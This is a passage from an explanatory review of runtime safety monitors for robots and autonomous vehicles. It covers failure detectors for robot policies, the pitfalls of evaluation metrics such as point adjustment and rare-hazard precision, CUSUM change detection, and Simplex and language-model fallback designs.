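ActProbe still depends on an accurate task description. In tests with the GR00T policy on coffee-making tasks, it scored 82.3 percent with the correct description, 75.2 percent with a similar task's description, and 40.0 percent, which is worse than guessing, with an unrelated task's description. When Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on GR00T and applied it to π0.5 without further training, its scores ranged from 58.1 to 70.2 percent across six categories of task.

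Using the first quarter of each run may also overstate how well the detectors work. If successful runs end as soon as the task is done, while failed runs continue to the time limit, the first quarter of a failed run lasts longer. The detector then has more time to produce a high score, and ActProbe also receives the elapsed time as an input.

### New conditions in simulation

A familiar task can also become harder when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) extend SAFE to deal with clutter, different lighting or reworded instructions. They alter the scene or the instruction without changing the goal, such as by adding an irrelevant object to the table or replacing "pick up the black bowl" with "grab the black bowl". Then they run the robot again and label the outcome. They call these runs contrast sets, and use them both to train the probe and to set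 its threshold. The policy may act quite differently once the scene has changed, so a contrast run isn't a matched copy of an original run.

They tested the result on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with many such changes, and measured the F1 score averaged over a range of thresholds. With π0, SAFE scored 0.71 and SAFECAST scored 0.75. With OpenVLA, SAFE scored 0.86 and SAFECAST 0.87, but 71 percent of OpenVLA's runs failed, so a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.83.

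Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried different lighting, coloured and marble table tops, and sentences in the passive voice. Pooling these variations generally gave worse results than using only the added objects and simple paraphrases, though one measure improved for π0. They acknowledge that SAFECAST may still fail under changes outside its contrast sets, and that it doesn't restore the statistical guarantee behind the threshold.

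### Results on real robots

The results are much weaker on real robots. Huang and colleagues took an ActProbe detector trained on a simulated arm and used it on a Unitree G1-D humanoid without further training. The robot had to pick up a yellow pear in 12 runs and a milk carton in another 12. A verdict was correct if the detector raised an alarm during a failed run or raised none during a successful one.

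| Detector | Pear | Milk carton | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 11 of 24 |
| SAFE | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 24 |
| Consistency of single plans | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 24 |

ActProbe did best, which is why Huang and colleagues describe this as successful transfer, but it did no better than the better of two trivial detectors, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does. Because every run either succeeds or fails, one of these two would have been right in at least 12 of the 24 runs. The consistency measure was wrong 23 times, which is unlikely by chance and suggests a badly placed threshold. Its scores might still separate successes from failures if engineers recalibrated it on the real robot.

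Rajaprakash and colleagues used real runs for both training and calibration. Their Franka robot arm ran two policies, and the test runs included new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The original π0 policy never succeeded in preliminary trials, so they first trained it further on 20 demonstrations. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Monitor | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
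| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE with both policies. With π0, though, it scored well below the trivial monitor, which always raises an alarm, and its score did not exceed 0.67 at any of the 15 threshold settings. A good detector should beat the trivial monitor, although the comparison is a little unfair because a constant alarm is useless in practice. The small amount of data may partly explain the result, since the π0 probe was trained on 44 ordinary runs and 32 contrast runs.

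Simulation may help with this shortage. On the real robot with π0, a probe trained on simulated runs, with its threshold set on real contrast runs, scored 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a probe that used only real data.

### Known failures and new ones

A detector trained on known failures can detect some failures on new tasks, at least in simulation. ActProbe's 73.8 percent on held-out tasks is clearly better than guessing. But a new task doesn't necessarily involve a new kind of failure. An arm may waver in front of a drawer much as it does in front of a mug, so a detector trained on one should detect the other.

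It is also unclear how much of this success comes from the examples of failure. In one test with π0.5, Huang and colleagues used the raw difference between resampled plans as the score, with no training. It reached 68.4 percent on seven held-out tasks, compared with 72.1 percent for ActProbe. Training on failures helped more on familiar tasks, where the raw difference reached 61.1 percent and ActProbe 69.7 percent. This would make sense if the examples mainly teach a detector about the tasks they come from.

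EvoEye improved on frames it had previously missed, but its new training runs came from the same two traffic situations as the test runs, so this isn't evidence about new kinds of failure either. A harder test would leave a whole type of failure out of training. For example, engineers could train a detector on robot arms that waver or drop things, then test it on arms that steadily pick up the wrong object. The experiments on EvoEye, ActProbe and SAFECAST split runs by traffic situation, task or condition, not by type of failure.

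A detector that reads only actions is most likely to miss mistakes in which the robot moves normally. When Rajaprakash and colleagues told π0 to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate, its success rate fell from over 90 percent to the 50s. They suggest that the policy may ignore the negation and make the movement it learned in training. That movement would be smooth, consistent and of normal size, so neither of ActProbe's two numbers would reveal the mistake. To catch it, a monitor has to compare the result with the instruction. Sentinel's vision-language model might do this if it interprets "except" correctly.

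## When an alarm counts as correct

Suppose a robot arm smoothly puts a bowl on the one plate its instructions ruled out, and a monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is correct if the monitor is supposed to detect failures, but false if it is supposed to detect unusual movements. Researchers have to decide what a monitor should detect before they can count its errors, and then choose a measure that combines the counts. Either choice can change which monitor looks best.

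### The usual measures

In the table, a "hazard" is anything the monitor should detect, and a "safe case" is anything else.

| Measure | Definition | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | Poor detection, if hazards are rare |
| Recall, or detection rate | Share of hazards that trigger an alarm | False alarms |
| False alarm rate | Share of safe cases that trigger an alarm | Misses |
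| Precision | Share of alarms that are correct | Misses, and the effect of how common hazards are in the test |
| F1 | 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall | Whether the errors are mostly misses or false alarms |
| Area under the ROC curve | Probability that a random hazard scores higher than a random safe case | Performance at the threshold in use |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | False alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of hazards | Performance at every other threshold |

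The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes, so the area under it averages over thresholds that no vehicle would use. Two invented monitors show how much that average can hide. Monitor A gives 60 percent of hazards a higher score than any safe case, but its scores don't separate the other 40 percent from safe cases. Monitor B gives every hazard a fairly high score, but 40 percent of safe cases score just as high.

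| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | 87.5% | 38% |
| Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms | 60% | 0.25% |

Detectors A and B have the same area under the ROC curve, and B has the lower false alarm rate at 95 percent detection. But if false alarms must be rare, only A is useful.

The 95 percent threshold also depends on the hazards in the test, and engineers have no examples of hazards that nobody has foreseen. Ferreira and colleagues also list the reverse measure, the detection rate when the monitor accepts 95 percent of safe cases. Engineers can set that threshold using only data from ordinary driving.

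### When hazards are rare

A monitor that accepts 95 percent of safe cases raises far too many false alarms for most driving. Suppose a monitor checks a car's driving in ten-second windows, and one window in 10,000 contains a real hazard. The monitor detects 95 percent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of safe windows. In 10,000 windows, or about 28 hours, it raises 0.95 correct alarms on average and about 500 false ones. The driver gets about 18 false alarms an hour, and only about one alarm in 527 is correct.

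If π is the share of windows with a hazard, r the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In a test where half the windows contain a hazard, the same monitor has a precision of 95 percent. On the road, where only 0.01 percent of windows contain one, its precision is 0.19 percent. Accuracy is also misleading there, because this monitor is right 95 percent of the time and one that never raises an alarm is right 99.99 percent of the time.

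For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 safe windows. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 88 hours of safe driving without a false alarm, even if the windows were independent.

Ferreira and colleagues prefer the area under the precision–recall curve when the numbers of hazards and safe cases differ greatly. A random score has an area of about 0.5 under the ROC curve however rare the hazards are, but its area under the precision–recall curve is roughly the share of hazards, here 0.0001. However, precision–recall areas aren't comparable between tests with different shares of hazards.

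Recorded driving rarely contains enough hazards to test a detector. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes real-world driving datasets as almost entirely uneventful. Researchers therefore often add hazards artificially, so the precision they report depends on the mix of hazardous and uneventful driving they chose.

### Three kinds of ground truth

The ground truth is the correct label for each run or image. Researchers can assign it by condition (was there fog?), by component error (did perception make a mistake?) or by system failure (did the robot hit something?).

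In an invented test, the delivery robot makes eight runs with three monitors. The image check looks for fog, the network comparison looks for disagreement between two perception networks, and the motion check looks for skidding or erratic movement.

| Run | Fog | Perception error | Collision | Image check | Network comparison | Motion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
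| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Alarm | Alarm | – |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Alarm | – | – |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | – | – | – |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | – | Alarm | Alarm |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | – | – | Alarm |
| 8 | No | No | No | – | – | Alarm |

The next table counts how many of the eight runs each monitor judged correctly.

| Ground truth | Image check | Network comparison | Motion check |
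|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Perception error | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Collision | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The image check falls from first place to second to last, although its alarms are the same throughout.

Each kind of label has a weakness. Labelling by condition is easy, but someone has to decide how thick mist must be to count as fog. Labelling by component error usually treats all errors as equally serious, although mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is worse than confusing two speed limit signs. Labelling by failure is closest to what matters, but it depends partly on luck. In run 2, perception may have missed a bin that was beside the robot's path. An alarm then counts as false, even though the same mistake could cause a collision the next day.

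Dario and colleagues' runway experiment shows the same effect with real monitors. Their check for unfamiliar images rejected 94.7 percent of the images with the heaviest artificial fog, which is excellent detection if every alarm on a foggy image counts as correct. But the network was wrong on only 29.3 percent of those images, so 70 percent of the alarms were false if an alarm counts as correct only when the network is wrong.

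### How early an alarm may come

A useful alarm comes before the failure, so researchers must also decide how early an alarm can come and still count as correct. If they label a frame as dangerous only when a collision follows within 3 seconds, an alarm 4 seconds before a crash is false when they score each frame, but may be correct when they score each run as a whole. Cheng and colleagues evaluate their monitor both ways.

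A generous time limit rewards chance. Suppose a monitor's alarms are pure noise and come at random 18 times an hour. The probability that at least one falls within a period of w hours before a failure is

1 − e^(−18w)

The noise would raise an alarm in the last ten seconds before 5 percent of failures, in the last minute before 26 percent and in the last ten minutes before 95 percent. With a ten-minute limit, it would therefore appear to predict 95 percent of failures. A detection rate means little unless the researchers also report the time limit and the false alarm rate. An alarm can also come too late for the vehicle to stop, so they also need to set a minimum time between the alarm and the failure.

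If an anomaly lasts for some time, researchers can judge an alarm by how soon it comes after the anomaly starts. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a review of measures for anomaly detection in time series, describes a rule that counts an anomaly as detected only if an alarm comes within its first k time steps. Another rule gives credit only for the part of the anomaly after the first correct alarm, which rewards early detection.

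### Point adjustment

Many researchers who work on time series, such as recordings from spacecraft or factory sensors, have used a much more forgiving rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags even one point in an anomalous stretch, they count every point in that stretch as detected, then calculate F1.

The usual justification for this rule is that one alarm is enough for a human operator to look at the data and find the whole anomaly. This is reasonable, since a robot also needs only one timely alarm per problem. But the rule counts a single lucky hit as many correct points, while each false alarm still counts as one point.

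Suppose a recording has 10,000 points, including ten anomalies of 100 points each, and a detector flags 3 percent of all points at random. On average it flags 30 of the 1,000 anomalous points and 270 of the 9,000 normal ones, so its precision is 10 percent, its recall 3 percent and its F1 about 0.05. It has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one point in a given anomaly, and adjustment then counts every point in that anomaly as detected. This gives the detector credit for about 952 anomalous points on average and raises its F1 to 0.86.

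*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) showed theoretically and experimentally that a random score can match the best published detectors under this rule. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which adjustment raises a detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* points out that calculating precision before the adjustment would avoid the problem. In the invented example, precision would stay at 10 percent and F1 would be 0.18. Kim and colleagues proposed a different remedy, PA%K, which adjusts a stretch only if the detector flags at least K percent of it.

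*Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports point-adjusted F1, but it also reports plain F1 and a summary of PA%K over all values of K.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random scores also do well on the measures that replaced point adjustment. The main test used 250 recordings, each with one anomaly that typically covered 0.34 percent of the recording. Lyu compared random and other uninformative scores with six real detectors, and counted how often the uninformative scores reached at least 90 percent of the best detector's result. The table shows the results when a researcher makes one, ten or 41 attempts and reports only the best.

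| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms near an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Random scores are unlikely to look good on any of these measures if they are tried only once. With many attempts, the best result on the ROC measure can look good because each recording has only one anomaly. Random scores may happen to be high throughout that short stretch, so the results vary widely around 0.5. On the precision–recall measure, the results stay close to the share of anomalous points, so picking the best of many attempts helps little.

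Although few researchers would submit random numbers, they often train a network several times from different random starting points and report the best result. Lyu's preprint includes no robot tests, but researchers could do the same in a robot test with only a handful of failures, so they should report every attempt, or at least how many they made.

### Safety gained and availability lost

None of these measures takes account of what the vehicle does after an alarm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three that do. They assign each situation a safety return S, which is low if an accident follows, and a mission return M, which measures progress on the task. Then they average over the test:

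safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(with perfect perception) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the total hazard that imperfect perception causes. If researchers judge each image separately and treat all errors alike, the three measures become the numbers of correct alarms, misses and false alarms per image.

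Guerin and colleagues tried this in the CARLA driving simulator, with a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with various defects in the camera images, such as smoke, sun flare or missing blocks of pixels. The monitor raised an alarm if the contrast was too low or if detected objects behaved implausibly, for instance by appearing suddenly in front of the car. Every alarm stopped the car immediately and ended the drive.

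| Judged by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the hazard when judged by perception errors, with little loss from false alarms. When judged by accidents, it prevented only about four out of eight, and the car lost 80 percent of its driving time. The loss is so much larger by the second measure because one false alarm can end a whole drive. Each run lasted 220 frames, so a false alarm at frame 20 counts as a single wrong decision by the first measure but as 200 lost frames by the second.

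The 80 percent figure is probably too pessimistic, because a real car could continue driving after a false alarm. But the simulated car stopped from one frame to the next, which overstates the safety gain.

False alarms can also reduce safety directly. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues simulated a drone choosing an emergency landing site from aerial images. A monitor re-examined each candidate site at higher resolution. If it rejected all of them, the drone would stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it was. The safety gain was 0.805 when measured on individual sites but 0.108 when measured on where the drone would land, partly because the monitor sometimes rejected the only good site.

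*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) has since used the three measures to compare perception monitors for cars. Dario and colleagues used the image-by-image version for their runway detector, which was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 ordinary test images. The last two columns follow from their figures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
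|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

A positive safety gain is not enough to show that a monitor works. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since together they catch about half of the errors. But the first two do little better than a monitor that rejects images at random, which would reject right and wrong answers at the same rate.

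This comparison puts the operating-domain monitor at a disadvantage, because the monitor is designed to reject images from outside the approach cone whether or not the network gets them right. Those rejections are correct if an alarm is judged by whether the image came from outside the cone.

The three measures also don't show how much availability is worth giving up for a gain in safety. Adding the check for unfamiliar images to the other two monitors catches about 2 more errors per 100 images, but rejects about 11 more correct answers. That might be acceptable if the pilot can easily take over, but not if every rejection means abandoning the landing. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

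### What published tests contain

Most published tests examine the detector alone. Ferreira and colleagues found a few common ways of building them. Researchers test for new classes of object by combining two image collections with different classes, or by leaving some classes of one collection out of training. They test for changed conditions by adding artificial noise, blur or weather to existing images, or by changing the weather in a simulator. They test for attacks by altering images to mislead the network.

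Tests on recorded data are easy to run and repeat, but they can make a system look safer than it is. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study by Haq and colleagues in which such tests missed several safety violations that appeared when the network drove in simulation. When the network is driving, an error in one frame may change where the car goes and therefore what the camera captures next, whereas a recording stays the same whatever the network does. But simulation differs from the real world and includes only the dangers that somebody has programmed.

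Running the monitor on real roads avoids both problems, but researchers have to record the data and label them afterwards. Ferreira and colleagues also found no standard benchmark, so a monitor with a 95 percent detection rate in one study may be worse than one with an 80 percent rate in another.

### From chosen anomalies to unknown ones

A monitor's detection rate applies only to the kinds of anomaly in the test. *Monitizer* (2024) presents a tool for designing and comparing monitors of neural networks. In its tests on a network that reads handwritten digits, different monitors were best at detecting different changes, such as noise, rotation or inverted colours. Tuning a monitor to detect one kind of anomaly also affected how well it detected others.

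A monitor's results can differ greatly even between similar anomalies. Dario and colleagues added two kinds of blur to their runway images, one like a lens out of focus and one like frosted glass. At medium strength, their check for unfamiliar images rejected every out-of-focus image, so it caught every network error on those images. With the frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16 percent of the errors. An engineer who tested only the out-of-focus blur might have concluded that the monitor could handle blur in general.

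When researchers test a monitor on types of anomaly left out of its design and tuning, the number of types matters more than the number of images. Suppose a monitor detects all ten omitted types. If those ten were a random sample of all possible types, the monitor could still miss up to 26 percent of types, at 95 percent confidence. Thousands more images of the same ten types would not lower that figure.

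Researchers can test only the types of anomaly they have thought of or already seen, so the types tested are not a random sample either. Whatever kept people from foreseeing an anomaly may also make it harder to detect. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in safety assurance, which traditionally requires engineers to know most of the relevant hazards in advance.

False alarms are easier to measure than missed dangers because ordinary operation supplies plenty of safe cases. An engineer can estimate how often a monitor will stop a delivery robot unnecessarily on its usual streets, but not how often it will miss a danger that nobody has imagined. Tests on chosen anomalies can still expose weaknesses. For example, if a monitor misses frosted blur, the claim that it detects every unusual condition is false.

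## When an alarm comes in time to help

A monitor could detect every danger in a test and still prevent no accidents if each alarm came too late for the vehicle to respond. The detection delay is the time from the start of a problem to the alarm. The lead time is the time from the alarm to the failure that would follow without intervention. An alarm is useful only if its lead time is at least as long as the fallback takes.

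### Half a second to react

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres

In fog, the car can detect objects up to 60 metres ahead. When a stationary lorry comes into view, the car has half a second, or 10 metres of travel, before it has to brake. The monitor has to raise the alarm and the fallback has to apply the brakes within that time.

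Without braking, the car would reach the lorry in 3 seconds, so an alarm after half a second has a lead time of 2.5 seconds. An alarm after one second still has a lead time of 2 seconds, but only 40 metres then remain, and the car hits the lorry at about 9 metres per second even with braking.

Driving more slowly gives the monitor and fallback more time, because the car needs less distance to stop and takes longer to cover the rest. At 15 metres per second it can stop in 28 metres, which leaves 2.1 seconds to react, more than four times as long as at 20 metres per second.

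### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor that takes ten readings a second gets only five readings in half a second. If it judges each reading separately, as the encoder check with its threshold of 3 does, it responds quickly to a large error but may take a long time to detect a small one. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from successive readings instead:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

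Here yᵢ is the latest normalised residual, and k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts from every residual. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum C exceeds a threshold h. It keeps a second sum to detect negative shifts.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with k = 0.5 and h = 5. After seven normal readings, the sum is 0.14. The average then rises by about 1.3 standard deviations, and the next five readings are 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43. The first raises the sum to 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59, and the next three raise it to 2.99, 4.35 and 4.98. The fifth raises it to 5.91, past h, and triggers the alarm, although none of the readings was close to 3.

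The same chapter compares the tests by average run length, which is the average number of readings before an alarm. The row for no shift shows how long each test runs before a false alarm, so higher is better there, while lower is better in the other rows.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Single reading above 3 or below −3 | CUSUM with k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
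| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-reading test and raises fewer false alarms. For shifts of three or more standard deviations, the single-reading test is faster because one or two readings are enough. Engineers therefore often run both tests, although this combines their false alarms.

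After a repair, when the fault may still be present, CUSUM can detect it sooner if the sum starts at half the alarm threshold (h/2) instead of zero. For a shift of one standard deviation, this cuts the average delay from 10.4 to 6.4 readings, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430 readings.

### What a higher threshold costs

At ten readings a second, a false alarm every 465 readings is one every 47 seconds, which is far too often for a working robot. Engineers can raise h to make false alarms less frequent. The next table uses a standard approximation for CUSUM with k = 0.5, and its delays are for a shift of one standard deviation.

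| Threshold h | Average detection delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 second | 47 seconds |
| 10 | 2 seconds | 2 hours |
| 15 | 3 seconds | 12 days |

The delay grows roughly linearly with the threshold h. After a shift of δ, each reading adds δ − k to the sum on average, so the sum reaches h after about h / (δ − k) readings.

The time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with the threshold, h. While nothing is wrong, the allowance keeps pulling the sum back towards zero, so only a run of unusually high readings can take it to the threshold. Each unit added to the threshold requires a longer run, which is less likely by about the same factor each time. For a one-sided sum of log-likelihood ratios, *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a minimum average of e^h readings before a false alarm.

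The logarithm comes from how CUSUM combines readings. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives the test from the ratio of the readings' probability if a shift has occurred to their probability if it has not. Each new reading multiplies this ratio, so it adds to the ratio's logarithm. Requiring evidence ten times as strong therefore raises the threshold by ln 10, or about 2.3. In the example above, this delays the alarm by about 4.6 readings, or roughly half a second.

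A single-reading test is much slower than CUSUM to detect small shifts. To limit false alarms to one every two hours, it would need a threshold of about 4.3, and it would then take about four minutes on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 2 seconds for CUSUM.

CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay in detecting a change of all tests with at least the same average time between false alarms, according to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022). This result assumes that engineers know how the readings behave before and after the change. The usual formulas also assume that the readings are independent. Successive video frames are not independent, so CUSUM can add up the same mistake many times.

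The size of the shift may also change with time. An approaching lorry fills more of the image in every frame, so the evidence gets stronger. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) adapts CUSUM to this case by comparing each reading with what an object should produce, given the number of steps since it first appeared. A threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings before a false alarm. For one false alarm in 100 hours at ten readings a second, γ is 3.6 million and the threshold is about 15.

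When the evidence is weak, even the best test can't raise a reliable alarm within half a second. If the lorry shifts the score by only one standard deviation, a CUSUM with one false alarm every two hours takes four times as long as that. The engineers then have to find a better signal, reduce the car's speed, or accept more false alarms. How many false alarms they can accept depends on how the car responds to each one.

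### Fallbacks and the time they need

The table shows common fallbacks for the car at 20 metres per second. The times for the remote operator and the driver are assumptions for illustration, because actual times vary widely with the person and the situation.

| Fallback | Time and distance needed | A case in which it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 15 metres per second | 1.25 seconds, 22 metres | Faster traffic is close behind |
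| Stop in the lane | 5 seconds, 50 metres | The car stops just after a blind bend |
| Switch to a simpler controller | One control step, then the time for its manoeuvre | The simpler controller uses the same faulty sensor |
| Call a remote operator | 10 seconds, 200 metres | The connection fails while the car is moving |
| Hand over to the driver | 5 seconds, 100 metres | The driver is asleep or misjudges the situation |

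Stopping can create a new hazard. Suppose the car stops in a live lane and a driver comes round a bend 60 metres behind it at 25 metres per second. If the driver reacts after 1 second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, their car hits the stopped one at about 14 metres per second. Stopping is still right if a lorry blocks the lane, but not if the alarm was false.

Handing control to the driver takes too long to prevent the collision with the lorry. The car can see only 60 metres ahead, but it would travel 100 metres before the driver took over and another 50 metres before it stopped. It has to start braking by itself while it alerts the driver. A remote operator is more useful once the vehicle has stopped or is moving slowly. A delivery robot travelling at 1 metre per second can stop within half a metre if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, then wait for an operator to decide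 what to do next.

Slowing down is often a good first response because it does little harm if the alarm is false and gains time if it is real. It also gives the monitor more data for every metre travelled. At ten readings a second, a car that slows from 20 to 10 metres per second moves 1 metre between readings instead of 2.

### A simpler controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. A decision module monitors the vehicle and switches to the simpler controller while the vehicle can still recover. Aerospace engineers call this general approach run time assurance, and the standard ASTM F3269 covers it for aircraft.

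*Certified Control* (2021) explains the design using two regions. The safe region contains the states in which the vehicle is within its operating limits and has avoided outcomes such as collisions. The recovery region is a smaller area inside it, from which the simpler controller can always keep the vehicle safe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the lorry, hasn't crashed, but it is outside the recovery region because it needs 50 metres to stop.

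The decision module checks only at intervals, so it can't wait until the car reaches the edge of that region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual remedy of shrinking the region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long each time step lasts. Suppose the module checks every 0.1 seconds and the complex controller might accelerate the car at 2 metres per second squared until the next check. The car would then travel 2 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second, and it would need another 51 metres to stop. The module should therefore switch if the lorry is less than about 53 metres away.

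Engineers disagree about how much of the design they must verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes some who thoroughly verify the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, and others who assume nothing about the backup. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use checks during operation instead of verifying the backup in advance. They prove the design safe and apply it to neural networks that prevent collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. Hodge and colleagues describe a related design by Musau and colleagues, who put switching logic around a learned controller. The logic calculates which states the system could soon reach and hands over to a safety controller if any are unsafe.

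These guarantees depend on the measurements, so the decision module won't switch if perception misses the lorry. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the safety controller and the decision module must both run correctly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the idea to perception and lets the learned and verified parts cooperate. It cites an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safety controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks.

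Simplex still influences work on learned systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases a research agenda on it, in which the monitor gets its thresholds from tests before release and its safety constraints from formal verification.

### A fast detector and a slow language model

Simplex works best when engineers can define the safe region in advance. But a drone delivering a parcel may find its landing site on fire or occupied by another drone, and the best response depends on the scene. A language model may be able to choose that response, but it takes time to answer.

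AESOP, the design in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, keeps the drone's options open during that time.

1. Before the flight, engineers define several recovery areas, such as a field and a car park.
2. During normal flight, the planner maintains a path to the goal and a path to each available recovery area. It requires the recovery paths to be identical for the first K seconds, where K is the longest time the language model should take.
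3. If the fast detector finds the scene unlike those in normal operation, the drone follows the shared part of the recovery paths while the language model considers the scene.
4. The language model either dismisses the alarm or picks a recovery area. The drone can still reach every area on offer, because the paths have not yet separated.

The drone usually slows down during the shared part, since that keeps more areas within reach.

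The researchers tested the AESOP planner in 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly, assuming that the language model took up to 1.5 seconds to answer. AESOP reached the area chosen by the model in every flight. A planner that also kept recovery paths available but did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23 percent of flights, and one that planned a recovery only after the model answered succeeded in 15 percent.

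The 100 percent result is not very surprising, because the researchers prove that AESOP will reach the chosen area if the model answers within K seconds and the drone moves as the planner predicts. The result also does not measure whether the model chose well. In a separate test on written descriptions of scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 selected a fallback for 89 percent of dangerous anomalies and 10 percent of harmless ones.

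On the real drone, finding objects and computing the embedding took about 0.05 seconds. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran remotely, took 3.1 seconds on average, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the flights, although in the air taxi test it caught only 82 percent of dangerous anomalies and flagged 28 percent of harmless ones as needing a fallback. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the trade-off between speed and careful reasoning may remain.

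The researchers set K to 4.3 seconds based on 500 trial queries, 95 percent of which were answered within that time. About one answer in twenty would arrive too late for the guarantee to apply, although none did during the flights. The researchers leave open whether the system could choose a fallback automatically when an answer is late.

The drone flew at less than 1 metre per second in these tests. It landed on a second box when another drone occupied its landing box, and went to a holding zone when both boxes were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also triggered the fast detector, but the language model dismissed the alarm and the drone landed as planned.

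A false alarm therefore delays the drone by a few seconds instead of ending the flight, so the detector can be more sensitive. But false alarms can still be too frequent. In driving simulations, the best language-based detector raised false alarms on 5 percent of observations when the researchers gave it a correct list of objects, and on 19 percent when the routes were new. At ten checks a second, even 5 percent would mean a false alarm every 2 seconds on average, so the car would hardly ever drive at normal speed. Accuracy also fell from about 95 to 70 percent when the lists came from the real object detector.

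The design is less useful for the car in fog. If the car waited 4.3 seconds for an answer without slowing down, it would travel 86 metres, well past the lorry. It could wait that long at constant speed and still stop within 60 metres only if it were driving at about 10.7 metres per second or less.

### Preparing the answer in advance

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a successor to AESOP that does the slow reasoning before an alarm. It prepares fallbacks during normal operation. A vision-language model looks for places that match a general strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof. Another model lists ways things could go wrong, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". After an alarm, the system compares descriptions of nearby objects with this list and plans a path that avoids dangerous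 objects.

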